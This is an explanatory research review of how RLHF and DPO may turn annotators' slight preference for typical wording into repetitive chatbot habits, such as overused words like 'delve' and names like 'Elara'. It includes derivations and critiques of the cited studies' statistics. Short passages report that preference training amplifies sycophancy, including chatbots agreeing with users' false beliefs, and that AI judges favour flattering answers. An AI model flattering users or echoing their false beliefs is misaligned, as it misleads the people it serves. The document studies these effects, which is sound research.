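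Zhang and colleagues' formula also takes the prompt into account, but a 300-word answer still has a larger share of its tokens late in the text, where prediction is easier, than a 30-word answer does. If annotators like long answers, as they often do, some of their preference for length will show up as a preference for typicality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* deals with this by including the difference in length as a separate term when it measures AI judges' preferences. The HelpSteer regression has no such term, but one would be easy to add. HelpSteer's annotators also rated coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a reanalysis could account for part of the clarity problem without new data.

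The formula also assumes that each extra unit of typicality helps by the same amount, which may be wrong. If annotators disliked strange or garbled sentences but had no preference between a cliché and a fresh phrase that works, the regression would still give a positive α, because the garbled, improbable answers would lose. A more useful check would be to plot the win rate against typicality across the whole range and see whether it keeps rising among well-written answers. The experiments on words and repetition discussed earlier give some reason to expect that it would level off or fall.

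Averaging predictability over a whole answer could also miss a real effect. *compar:IA* cites research on prefix bias, in which the early part of an answer has a disproportionate influence on people's choices. A stock opening might win an annotator over, but 200 less predictable words after it would obscure its effect in the average. The same paper warns that open-ended prompts make it hard to separate the effect of an answer's style from what users genuinely prefer.

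Finally, neither test includes data on what the annotators had read, so even a perfect control for quality would show only a preference for typical wording, not for wording familiar to the annotators.

### What later work has added

Zhang and colleagues' paper has since passed peer review. *icml 2026*, a catalogue of papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, lists it as a poster for 7 July 2026. In the abstract on the conference's site, Zhang and colleagues make the same claims as in the preprint, including that they verified the bias on preference datasets, but give no values for α. The figures above come from the October 2025 preprint.

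Other researchers have started to treat the finding as established. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites it for the claim that annotators tend to favour answers with higher base-model likelihood, even when matched on correctness. That is a fair summary of the HelpSteer test, but the citation adds no new evidence. No independent team seems to have published a rerun of the regression that includes length or clarity, which is surprising because it would take little work.

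### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment would be much more convincing than more regressions on old ratings, although those could narrow the possibilities. It would start with two versions of an answer with the same facts, order, length and formatting. One might read "yeast feeds on the sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide", and the other "yeast eats the sugars in the dough and breathes out carbon dioxide". Both are easy to follow, but the first sounds more like a textbook. The researchers would use a base model to check that the first is more probable.

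People should probably write these pairs by hand. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, an attempt to generate them with a story-writing model failed because some of the less predictable stories stopped making sense.

The researchers would then have to show that the versions are equally good. They could give each version to different readers and test what they understood. If both groups answer questions about yeast equally well and equally fast, neither version is much clearer. This would be better than asking people to rate clarity, because readers may mistake familiar wording for clear wording. If the researchers kept only pairs with equal clarity ratings, they might remove the bias they were looking for.

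To test whether familiarity matters, the researchers would need to vary what annotators have read while keeping the answers the same. They could randomly assign half of the annotators to spend the week before the test reading articles containing "gives off carbon dioxide", and the other half to read articles containing "breathes out carbon dioxide". Everyone would then compare the same two answers. The answers' quality and their probability under the base model are the same for both groups, so if each group leans toward the phrase it has been reading, exposure must be the reason.

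A week of reading may be too little to change how much annotators like common phrases, since Zajonc's work suggests that ten more encounters make almost no difference after a thousand. The experiment would be more likely to detect an effect with rarer phrases. Researchers could also recruit people who grew up with different expressions, such as British and American annotators. This would test the effect of years of exposure instead of a week's, but the two groups would also differ in other ways.

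It would also help to warn half of the annotators in a text experiment not to favour familiar phrases. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), a study of how software scores images, has a useful model for the instructions. Its six annotators saw two images in random order and chose the one that better matched a description, or marked a tie. They were told not to prefer an image for being more common or prototypical unless the description required it. If a similar warning weakened the preference for familiar phrases, this would suggest that the unwarned annotators had been relying on familiarity without meaning to, much as people stopped preferring easy pictures once they could attribute their feelings to the background music.

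The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If people chose the typical version 57% of the time, about 400 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they chose it 53% of the time, which is closer to the TL;DR results, the same chance of detection would require about 2,200 choices.

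## How could a slight preference become a strong habit?

Annotators who pick the more typical of two answers 57% of the time have only a slight preference, yet chatbots trained on such choices can tell the same joke again and again. Zhang and colleagues explain this algebraically. RLHF converts differences in reward into ratios of probabilities, and when the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak, a small difference in reward produces a large ratio.

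### From a bias to an exponent

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over all possible answers y:

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

The first term in the brackets is the reward, and the other two are the penalty written out. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), we can take β outside the sum:

β Σ π(y) [log(π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) − log π(y)]

The brackets now compare the chatbot's probability for each answer with the quantity π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). These quantities don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

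π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is zero when π matches π* and positive otherwise, so the best possible chatbot is π*. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the same proof and credits the result to the 2023 paper that introduced DPO.

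The next step is to insert the reward that includes typicality bias, r_true + α log π_ref + ε:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r_true(y)/β) · e^((α/β) log π_ref(y)) · e^(ε/β) / Z

The noise term cancels again, this time against the same factor in Z. The bias term is just another way of writing π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Collecting the powers of π_ref gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · e^(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

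The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Without bias, γ is 1. Any positive α makes γ larger, which raises the share of answers that were already probable and lowers the share of the rest.

The penalty rewards typical text even when annotators don't prefer it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of the KL divergence into two parts. One is the chatbot's entropy, which is high when it spreads its probability over many answers. The other is the average log-likelihood of its answers under the reference model. Both parts have weight β in the objective. Typicality bias adds α to the log-likelihood weight only, so γ is the log-likelihood weight divided by the entropy weight, (β + α)/β.

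### When several answers are equally good

Suppose a base model produces one of three jokes about coffee, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the jokes are equally good, the factor e^(r_true/β) is the same for all three and cancels. For γ = 2, we square the probabilities to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divide each by their total, 0.38.

| γ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Chance of the first joke five times running |
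|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 66% |

With β = 0.1, γ is 5 when α is 0.4. Annotators with that bias would choose the first joke over the third only 59% of the time, but the tuned chatbot would tell the first joke 98 times as often as the third, up from 2.5 times as often in the base model.

Real differences in quality can outweigh the bias. If the third joke were better by 0.5 points of true reward, enough on its own to win 62% of comparisons, its weight would grow by a factor of e^5, or about 148. Even at γ = 5, it would become the chatbot's most common joke, with a share of 59%. When a question has one right answer, the quality gap between answers is much larger, so typicality should matter little. Zhang and colleagues note that their argument doesn't require answers to be exactly tied in quality. They expect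 trouble in simulated conversations as well as creative writing.

They also compare the effect to a change of temperature, the setting that controls how closely a chatbot sticks to probable tokens. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) explains that the usual temperature setting works differently because it acts on one token at a time, while an exponent like γ acts on whole answers. Suppose a model opens with "Why" 60% of the time, split evenly between two jokes, and with "Cold" 40% of the time, always telling the cold-brew joke. The cold-brew joke is the most probable whole answer, so γ = 2 raises its share to 47%. Halving the temperature from 1 instead squares the token probabilities, which favours "Why" as the opening and cuts the cold-brew joke to 31%.

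A developer can get a similar effect without further training by having the chatbot write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this also amplifies whatever is common among high-scoring answers. If the chatbot made four attempts at a coffee joke and the three jokes' scores differed only because of familiarity, the first joke would win whenever it appeared, which is 94% of the time. The size of α wouldn't matter, because the choice depends only on how the answers rank.

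### The same optimum without a reward model

DPO has no reward model, but it starts from the same solution. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

DPO substitutes this expression for the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. The term β log Z is the same for both answers in a preference pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its probabilities, relative to the reference model's, predict the annotators' choices.

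Suppose again that annotators choose the first joke over the third 59% of the time, or odds of about 1.44. With β = 0.1, the formula fits those choices only if the chatbot's ratio between the two jokes is multiplied by the tenth power of those odds, about 39. That raises the ratio from 2.5 to 98, the same as before. Slocum and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO share this optimum. The two methods can still produce different chatbots because neither is guaranteed to reach it, and Xiao and colleagues review studies in which DPO did worse in practice.

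### How large is the effect?

Zhang and colleagues don't give a value for γ in their derivation. If α is 0.57, their estimate with Llama 3.1 405B, and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7 and the first joke would have a share of 97%.

This calculation puts a per-token α into a formula for whole answers. For an answer of L tokens, we first have to divide α by L:

γ = 1 + α/(βL)

For a 200-token answer, γ is then 1 + 0.57/20, or about 1.03. This figure follows from the paper's definitions, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it. They describe the fit as per-token and then derive γ for whole answers without commenting on the difference. They do the same in their ICLR submission.

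The correction matters less for short answers. With β = 0.1, a 15-token joke has a γ of 1.38, which changes the shares of the three jokes from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16, too small a shift to call a habit. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, γ would be 2.9 and the first joke's share would be 0.77. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so 0.1 is at the cautious end.

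A γ of 1.03 can still have a large effect, because it applies to the probabilities of long texts, which can differ enormously. If two equally good 200-token answers differ in average log-likelihood by 0.5 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), the bias gives the more typical one 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.285 points of extra reward. Dividing by β gives 2.85, so training multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical answer by e^2.85, or about 17. Across the 95% interval for α, this factor ranges from 9 to 35. A gap of 0.5 is a little less than one standard deviation in the matched HelpSteer pairs, so it isn't unusual there, although answers from a single reference model might differ less.

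The reference model already favours the more typical of these two answers by far more than that. Over 200 tokens, the gap adds up to 100 nats, or odds of about 10^43 to 1. But any particular 200-token answer is very unlikely, and unusual answers can be common as a group because there are so many of them. So it makes more sense to ask how the bias affects whole groups of answers.

Suppose a reference model explains why bread rises in stock phrases half the time and in fresher phrases the other half. The explanations are all equally good and 200 tokens long, but the stock ones have an average log-likelihood 0.5 nats per token higher. Multiplying the odds by 17 raises their share from 50% to roughly 95%. Stock explanations with the same average log-likelihood keep their relative chances, so the chatbot still has many ways to word its answer. The published α would therefore be enough to produce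 a strong habit of style, but it wouldn't make a chatbot repeat one long answer word for word, as a γ of 6.7 would.

The effect also depends on how often the reference model uses stock phrases. If it used them only 1% of the time, the same factor would raise their share to about 15%, and a phrase it never used would stay unused. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for any feature an answer may or may not have, including the use of stock phrases. The change in how often the feature appears depends on the rewards of answers with and without it, and on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that have it. They apply the theorem to chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, and in their computational experiments, gaps in reward shifted behaviour in every set-up they considered.

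### When the majority takes everything

RLHF can narrow a chatbot's answers even when annotators have no bias toward typical text. Xiao and colleagues assume a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, they argue, a chatbot choosing between them should recommend apples 70% of the time. Standard RLHF has a different optimum.

One reason is that β is usually well below 1. The optimum raises the odds among annotators to the power 1/β, so with β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither fruit, odds of 7 to 3 become about 4,800 to 1. Slocum and colleagues calculate that the model would give the answer preferred by an 80% majority 99.9999% of the time. For the 60% of annotators who clicked on the police-report joke, the figure is 98%.

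The other reason is that the reference model's bias carries over. Even with β = 1, if the reference model recommends oranges 90% of the time, the tuned chatbot would recommend apples only 21% of the time, even though most people prefer apples. In the extreme case, the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, and the tuned chatbot hardly ever gives that answer, however much people like it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse.

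To test whether this happens in practice, they generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and calculated how the reference model would divide its probability between the two. With both Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the split was very often close to 0% against 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, but long answers would produce this pattern even if both were the same length. A difference of just 0.05 nats per token in log-probability between two 200-token answers gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. Even a model that wrote a new story every time would therefore produce similarly lopsided splits, so the result is weak evidence that the models' answers lacked variety.

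Preference collapse and typicality bias are separate explanations, but they can work together. A small β amplifies any consistent preference, including one for longer or friendlier answers. If annotators were evenly split between equally good jokes, the chatbot would keep the reference model's proportions. Typicality bias would add the same preference across thousands of unrelated prompts. Because a small β would amplify other consistent preferences too, researchers can't tell from a chatbot's repetitiveness which preference caused it.

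Favouring the majority is not always a fault. Xiao and colleagues want chatbots to match people's preferences only on matters of opinion or taste, not on questions with a single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues add that disagreement among annotators is partly random error, which going with the majority filters out. Neither point applies much to jokes, because annotators can disagree about them without anyone being wrong.

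Researchers also disagree about which part of the objective is to blame. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising average reward, whose effect the penalty only limits. Xiao and colleagues' own analysis partly supports this view, since they show that without any penalty, even a 51% majority would determine every answer. The penalty does prevent total collapse because, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* points out, every answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability at the optimum. But a probability of 0.0001% is too small to help someone asking for a different joke. At the usual settings, the penalty seems to limit collapse too weakly while also pulling the chatbot toward the reference model's favourites.

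### What the algebra takes for granted

These results describe the optimum of the RLHF objective, which real training may not reach. Xiao and colleagues assume that the chatbot can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the exact optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which leaves the chatbot closer to the reference model. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments with standard RLHF, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduced the entropy of Llama-2-7B's answers only from 1.05 to 0.92, and the entropy of OPT-1.3B's answers hardly changed. At the exact optimum, the same change in β would raise every ratio produced by the reward to the tenth power. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or the reward model may have given most answers similar scores.

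The algebra also assumes a reward model that predicts annotators' choices perfectly, including their biases. With limited data, a reward model may miss a slight preference for typical wording or exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that standard training can magnify small quirks in preference data. The scale of the scores also matters, because reward and β affect the optimum only through their ratio. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a β below 1 may partly correct inaccurate learned scores, in which case it would exaggerate people's preferences less than the formula implies.

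Finally, the derivation uses π_ref for two models that are often different. The bias term measures typicality under a base model, while the penalty usually compares the chatbot with the model produced by SFT. If we keep them apart, the optimum for equally good answers is

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β)

and the two factors no longer merge into a single power. The bias can then even make answers more varied. Suppose SFT had reversed the three jokes' probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With α equal to β, the tuned chatbot would tell them with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.31 and 0.34. A complete reversal is unlikely, since SFT starts from the base model and probably keeps many of its favourites. SFT may also have narrowed the range of answers already: *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a study in which models' answers became more concentrated at every stage of training after the base model.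 In that case, the penalty would hold the chatbot close to a model that already had strong habits.

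## Do annotators' choices explain "delve" and other overused words?

Chatbots use some words far more often than people do, which is known as lexical overuse. The best-known example is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. They also had ChatGPT-3.5 generate about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Twenty-one words, including "intricate", "underscore" and "realm", had become more common for no obvious reason and also appeared more often in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the human originals.

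ChatGPT wrote "delves" 183 times per million words. The rate was below one per million in news text, on Wikipedia and across all the biomedical abstracts, so a model that simply reproduced such text would rarely use the word. Juzek and Ward thought annotators might be responsible, and ran two experiments to test whether people choose texts that contain "delve" and other overused words.

### Abstracts with and without "delve"

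In the first experiment, 201 people in India compared pairs of short abstracts about the same paper. ChatGPT wrote both versions, one with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. In half of the 30 test pairs, "delve" or one of its forms appeared in the first sentence of one version. To hide the experiment's purpose, Juzek and Ward showed each person only five test pairs, mixed with ten pairs in which neither version contained any of the words.

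After exclusions, 607 ratings of test pairs remained. Slightly more favoured the version without the overused words, but the difference from the filler pairs was not significant (p = 0.17). In the pairs with an early "delve", raters chose the version without it about 58% of the time (p = 0.02). In the other pairs, they chose the version with overused words about 52% of the time, which could easily be chance (p = 0.65).

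Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants marked "delve" down because they had come to associate it with AI. Annotators who compared answers before ChatGPT's release had no such association, so the participants' reaction isn't evidence of how those annotators would have judged the word.

The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a slight preference. If people chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, 607 independent ratings would give a significant result only about one time in five. Forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some of the prose awkward. One abstract on spinal injuries claimed that its findings "surpass previous knowledge", and a participant could reject that sentence without objecting to the word "surpass".

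Juzek and Ward call the experiment inconclusive and their evidence on RLHF mixed, but later papers have described their findings less cautiously. For example, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites them as concluding that preference training is the most likely origin of these words.

### From one "nuanced" to about ninety

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for when in training the overuse appears. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of a Meta model, Llama 3.2-3B Base and the tuned Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, and compared their continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

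The percentage for "nuanced" is imprecise. The published Base rates are all multiples of about 0.6, so 0.6 probably represents a single use, compared with about ninety by Instruct. Chance still could not produce a rise that large. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base did, it used 813 more than the human authors had in the real second halves, so the differences don't arise simply because Base underuses words that people use. A few words, such as "radar", seem to reflect the topics of particular abstracts.

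Much of the overuse therefore arises during the training that turns the base model into a chatbot. For Llama, that training included DPO, but also SFT and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other steps promote particular words. But if "nuanced" is common in the SFT examples, the model can learn to overuse it before annotators compare any answers.

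*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that base models matched human style more closely than tuned ones, with the base version of Llama 3.1 the closest. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. The article suggests this is partly because its training text contained no output from earlier language models. These comparisons suggest that tuning in general, and perhaps training on text written by other chatbots, contributes to the difference from human style, but they don't isolate the effect of annotators' choices.

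### A preference of 52.4%

Juzek and Ward's second experiment tested annotators' choices directly. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and removed versions that were too long or short or that contained any of the 21 words from 2024, including "delve". They scored each remaining version by how many Instruct-favoured words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The two groups of abstracts averaged 105 and 104 words.

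The researchers recruited 400 people from countries where AI companies might find annotators, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and participants preferred the versions with more of the overused words in 52.4% of them (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

That test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, but each of the 213 remaining participants supplied about 19 of them, and each pair received about 135. If one abstract in a pair is better organised, it will collect many votes for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. With only 30 pairs, a few such differences could produce a result like 52.4%.

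Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model to allow for differences between people and between pairs. It gave an intercept of 0.524 with z = 33.2, which they take as confirmation. A z-value is the distance between an estimate and a reference value, measured in standard errors. The reference here appears to be zero, which would mean that nobody ever chose the word-rich version, rather than the 0.5 of an even split.

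Juzek and Ward don't report a test of whether their estimate of 0.524 differs from 0.5, but their published figures are enough to calculate one. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of 0.0158, so the estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. This difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13), and the 95% interval runs from 49.3% to 55.5%.

The arithmetic is right only if the researchers coded a choice of the word-rich version as 1 and the other choice as 0. They don't state their coding, but this one would produce an intercept equal to the raw share of 52.4%. They did state a 0/1 coding in 2024, when the evenly matched filler pairs had an intercept of 0.500. If they had used −1 and 1 instead, an intercept of 0.524 would mean that the word-rich versions were chosen 76% of the time.

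Even 1.5 may be too high. The model's estimated variance between participants is 0.104. With 213 participants, that variance alone implies a standard error of about 0.022. The published z-value is based on a smaller standard error, 0.0158, so the model may not have fully accounted for repeated ratings by the same person.

Annotators may still have this preference. If the true preference rate is 52.4%, the RLHF optimum would multiply the odds of the word-rich version by 2.6 at β = 0.1, and by about 120 at β = 0.02. At the ends of the 95% interval, with β = 0.1, the odds would fall by a quarter or rise ninefold. The experiment is therefore compatible with no effect and with one large enough to explain much of the overuse.

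The pairs with "nuanced" fit the preference explanation worst. One use of the word adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the average total for word-rich versions, yet the word-rich versions in these pairs won only 46.6% of the time. In the other pairs they won 54.5% of the time, which implies that about 8 of the 30 pairs contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out, as "delve" may have done. They could be right, but they noticed the split only after seeing the results, so the 54.5% isn't a fair test of the remaining words.

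The researchers excluded 46.8% of the participants, most of them for failing attention checks, and report that such rates are normal in online research. Excluding careless participants makes sense because their clicking would pull any real preference toward 50%. But annotators who work under time pressure may read more like the people who were excluded. If hurried readers are the ones impressed by certain words, the exclusions also removed some of the real preference for those words.

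The abstracts in a pair also differed in more than the scored words. Llama wrote each version separately, so sentence structure and emphasis could vary too. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and found no clear pattern in these other differences, but acknowledge that they can't rule one out. Swapping single words in an otherwise identical abstract would have avoided the problem, but the effect would have been smaller and the study would have needed many more ratings.

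### The annotators' own English

If annotators do prefer these words, it may be because the words are common in their own English. Hern (2024) made this argument about "delve" in a *Guardian* column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. AI companies hire annotators in African countries where many people speak English and wages are low, and Hern reported that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. Willison (2024) summarised the column on his blog and connected it with a quarrel on Twitter, where Nigerians had taken offence at the investor Paul Graham's suggestion that "delve" is a sign of bad writing.

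The conjecture would explain how a word could be familiar to annotators and rare in a model's training text. But annotators could also have taught the model "delve" by using it in the SFT examples they wrote. So even proof that the word came from Nigerian English would not show that it came from annotators' preferences. Also, most of the InstructGPT contractors in OpenAI's small survey were from outside Africa.

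In 2024, Juzek and Ward checked the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no variety of English in which they were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the samples are small. Most contain about a million words, and "delve" appears once or twice per million words in news text and on Wikipedia. A sample from a country where people used it three times as often might contain three to six uses, which is hard to tell from chance.

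The experiments don't settle the matter either. The Indian participants disliked early uses of "delve", but the conjecture is mainly about Africa. The mostly African participants never saw the word, because Juzek and Ward had removed it. Neither experiment included British or American readers, so readers everywhere may share a preference for abstracts with more of the overused words.

The annotators' age may also explain the overused words. Almost all 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and annotators tend to be young. Juzek and Ward suggest that chatbots may have picked up younger people's vocabulary and sped up an ordinary language change. Researchers would need to show the same pairs to older and younger readers in several countries to separate the effects of age from those of dialect.

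### Overused but not typical

These words are hard to explain by typicality bias as Zhang and colleagues define it, because Llama Base hardly ever wrote "nuanced". Suppose a base model would write "examines" ten times as often as "delves into" at the same point in a sentence. With γ = 1.38, the value calculated earlier for a 15-token joke, training with this bias would raise that ratio from 10 to about 24, making "delve" rarer.

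In 2024, Juzek and Ward also compared how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions, which were full of the overused words, were to Llama models. The ChatGPT versions were slightly less predictable to Llama 2's base model, with a per-word entropy of 1.633 against 1.616, but clearly more predictable to its chat version, at 0.886 against 1.051. Llama 3 showed a similar reversal, but the ChatGPT versions were already slightly more predictable to Llama 3.1's base model. Entropy is not the same as log-likelihood, and other features of ChatGPT's style also affect it. Still, these results don't suggest that base models generally treat this kind of writing as much more typical than human writing.

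Some overused phrases do look typical. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and listed the three-word sequences that each model overused most, ignoring small words. "Took deep breath" was on the list for 45% of the models and "heart pounding chest" for 25%. These are clichés of human fiction, so a base model may well assign them high probability, and training that favours typical text could make them even more common.

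A preference for typical text wouldn't necessarily keep "delve" out of a chatbot's answers, either. Replacing one word in a 100-token answer with a word ten times less probable lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.023 per token. Annotators who like typical text would still tend to choose the answer if the rest of it is conventional. A rare word can therefore survive training, but something else has to make it common.

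One possible explanation is that annotators prefer words that are familiar to them but that the model assigns low probability. In that case, log-likelihood would be a poor measure of familiarity. If extra encounters matter most for rare words, as Zajonc's work suggests, modest differences in what people read could affect how much they like "delve". This preference might not show up in the HelpSteer regression, which measures the predictability of whole answers. But nobody has recorded how often annotators had encountered these words, so there is no direct evidence for this explanation.

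Annotators could also take certain words as signs of quality. Juzek and Ward propose that rushed annotators judge unfamiliar text by its vocabulary, because checking the words is quicker than checking the content. Someone who can't assess a claim about bacterial signalling may still think that "intricate" and "underscore" sound like a competent scientist. Annotators would then prefer these words because they are a little unusual, which is nearly the opposite of preferring text because it is easy to read. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to give higher scores to text that contains these words.

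The second idea better explains the reactions to "delve" and "nuanced". People stop treating a word as a sign of quality once they see it as a sign of AI, but talking about a word doesn't make it less familiar. Familiarity could explain the reactions only if we also assume that people tired of the words or came to distrust them. The two ideas also predict different results under time pressure. If the second idea is right, hurried readers should rely more on impressive words, including those that are equally rare in every variety of English. If dialect is the cause, readers in Lagos and London should disagree about particular words however long they have to decide.

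### Who likes the name Elara?

In fiction, chatbots overuse certain names as well as certain words. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German. On average, a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its named characters. "Elara" was one of the two most common names in all four languages. The five most common names in the stories overlapped with the five most common in official name records only in French, where "Leo" was on both lists. It went to 16.6% of the characters but only 0.7% of French babies.

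Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite typicality bias as a root cause of this repetition, but the name "Elara" is even harder to explain that way than "delve". In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found "Elara" 1,221 times per million words. The rate rounded to zero in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, and was 1.2 per million in the fiction among the web text used to train Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. If training had simply favoured the names a base model finds most probable, the heroines would have had more ordinary names.

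There is little sign that readers like the name "Elara" either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had three readers, one of them the first author, compare ordinary chatbot stories with stories whose names came from a method that avoids repetition. The readers found the less repetitive names more natural in six pairs and the ordinary names more natural in two, and they tied on four. That is too few decisions to show a preference in either direction. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, other names became common instead. Google's Gemma, for example, named 44 characters "Hemlock". The tendency to reuse a few names therefore seems to be separate from whatever makes "Elara" one of them.

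The names that models favour also differ. In the stories Hamilton and Mimno studied, Google's model favoured "Elias", OpenAI's "Mara" and Olmo "Elara", while Anthropic's rarely used any of the three. These differences could reflect the tastes of each company's own annotators, but a general human preference for familiar names would not predict them.

Because Olmo's training data are public, Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. They counted stories containing any of 11 overused words, including the three names and "lighthouse". These made up 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the DPO data and 10.9% of those used in reinforcement learning. The higher share in the preferred stories may not reflect annotators' preferences, because according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preference pairs for the reasoning version of the model contain no human choices. The developers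 took each preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and each rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI judge scored the answers to open-ended requests.

So "Elara" could become common in Olmo's stories without any annotator choosing it at those stages. Annotators may still have had an indirect influence, if human preferences shaped the Qwen models whose answers Olmo learned to imitate. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may also steer the model away from the many stories in its data that contain adult content or copyrighted characters, and toward the harmless remainder, where lighthouse keepers are more common. About 3,000 of the 79,000 stories contain one of the 11 words. Retraining Olmo without those stories would show whether they are the source. Hamilton and Mimno did not run this test, though the data for it are public.

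## Do reward models and AI judges learn to favour familiar wording?

Annotators' choices influence a chatbot through a reward model, which scores answers that no annotator has seen. If annotators prefer familiar wording, the reward model may learn that preference, miss it or exaggerate it. It may also have a preference that didn't come from the annotators' labels. The same is true of AI judges, the language models that now supply many preference labels in place of people. When a reward model or AI judge favours certain wording, annotators are therefore responsible only if it learned to do so from their labels.

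### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests scorers on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one surface feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, the researchers collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer them and then rewrite each answer to add the feature. Because rewriting can accidentally change other things, they then had GPT-4o remove the feature from the rewritten answer, and compared the two rewritten versions. One jargon example pairs "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" with a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

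Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, and online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for the other features. The researchers then compared the majority's choices with the scores from four reward models.

The reward models gave the longer answer the higher score 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models scored answers with lists higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred lists about as often. Across all five features, the reward models' scores went against the majority's choice on 39.4% of pairs. Individual annotators also differed from their group's majority on 14% to 28% of pairs, depending on the feature, so some disagreement is normal.

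For jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Given the two rates above, they would have disagreed on about 49% if their choices had been unrelated to people's. The reward models' scores were therefore no use for predicting when people would accept technical language.

Three commercial models acting as AI judges also differed from people, favouring the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

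None of the five features is familiar wording, and length, lists and flattery have little connection to it. Vagueness is slightly more related, because sweeping phrases such as "enhances well-being" are often stock phrases, but a vague answer also gives the reader less information.

Jargon is the most relevant feature, and the result counts against the familiar-phrasing explanation. Technical terms are unfamiliar to most readers, and people usually rejected answers that used them, perhaps because of the unfamiliarity or because the answers were harder to understand. The reward models' scores reflected little of this dislike. If people were showing a preference for familiar wording, the models had learned too little of it. The scores fit better with Juzek and Ward's suggestion that impressive vocabulary can be mistaken for quality.

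### What the labels contributed

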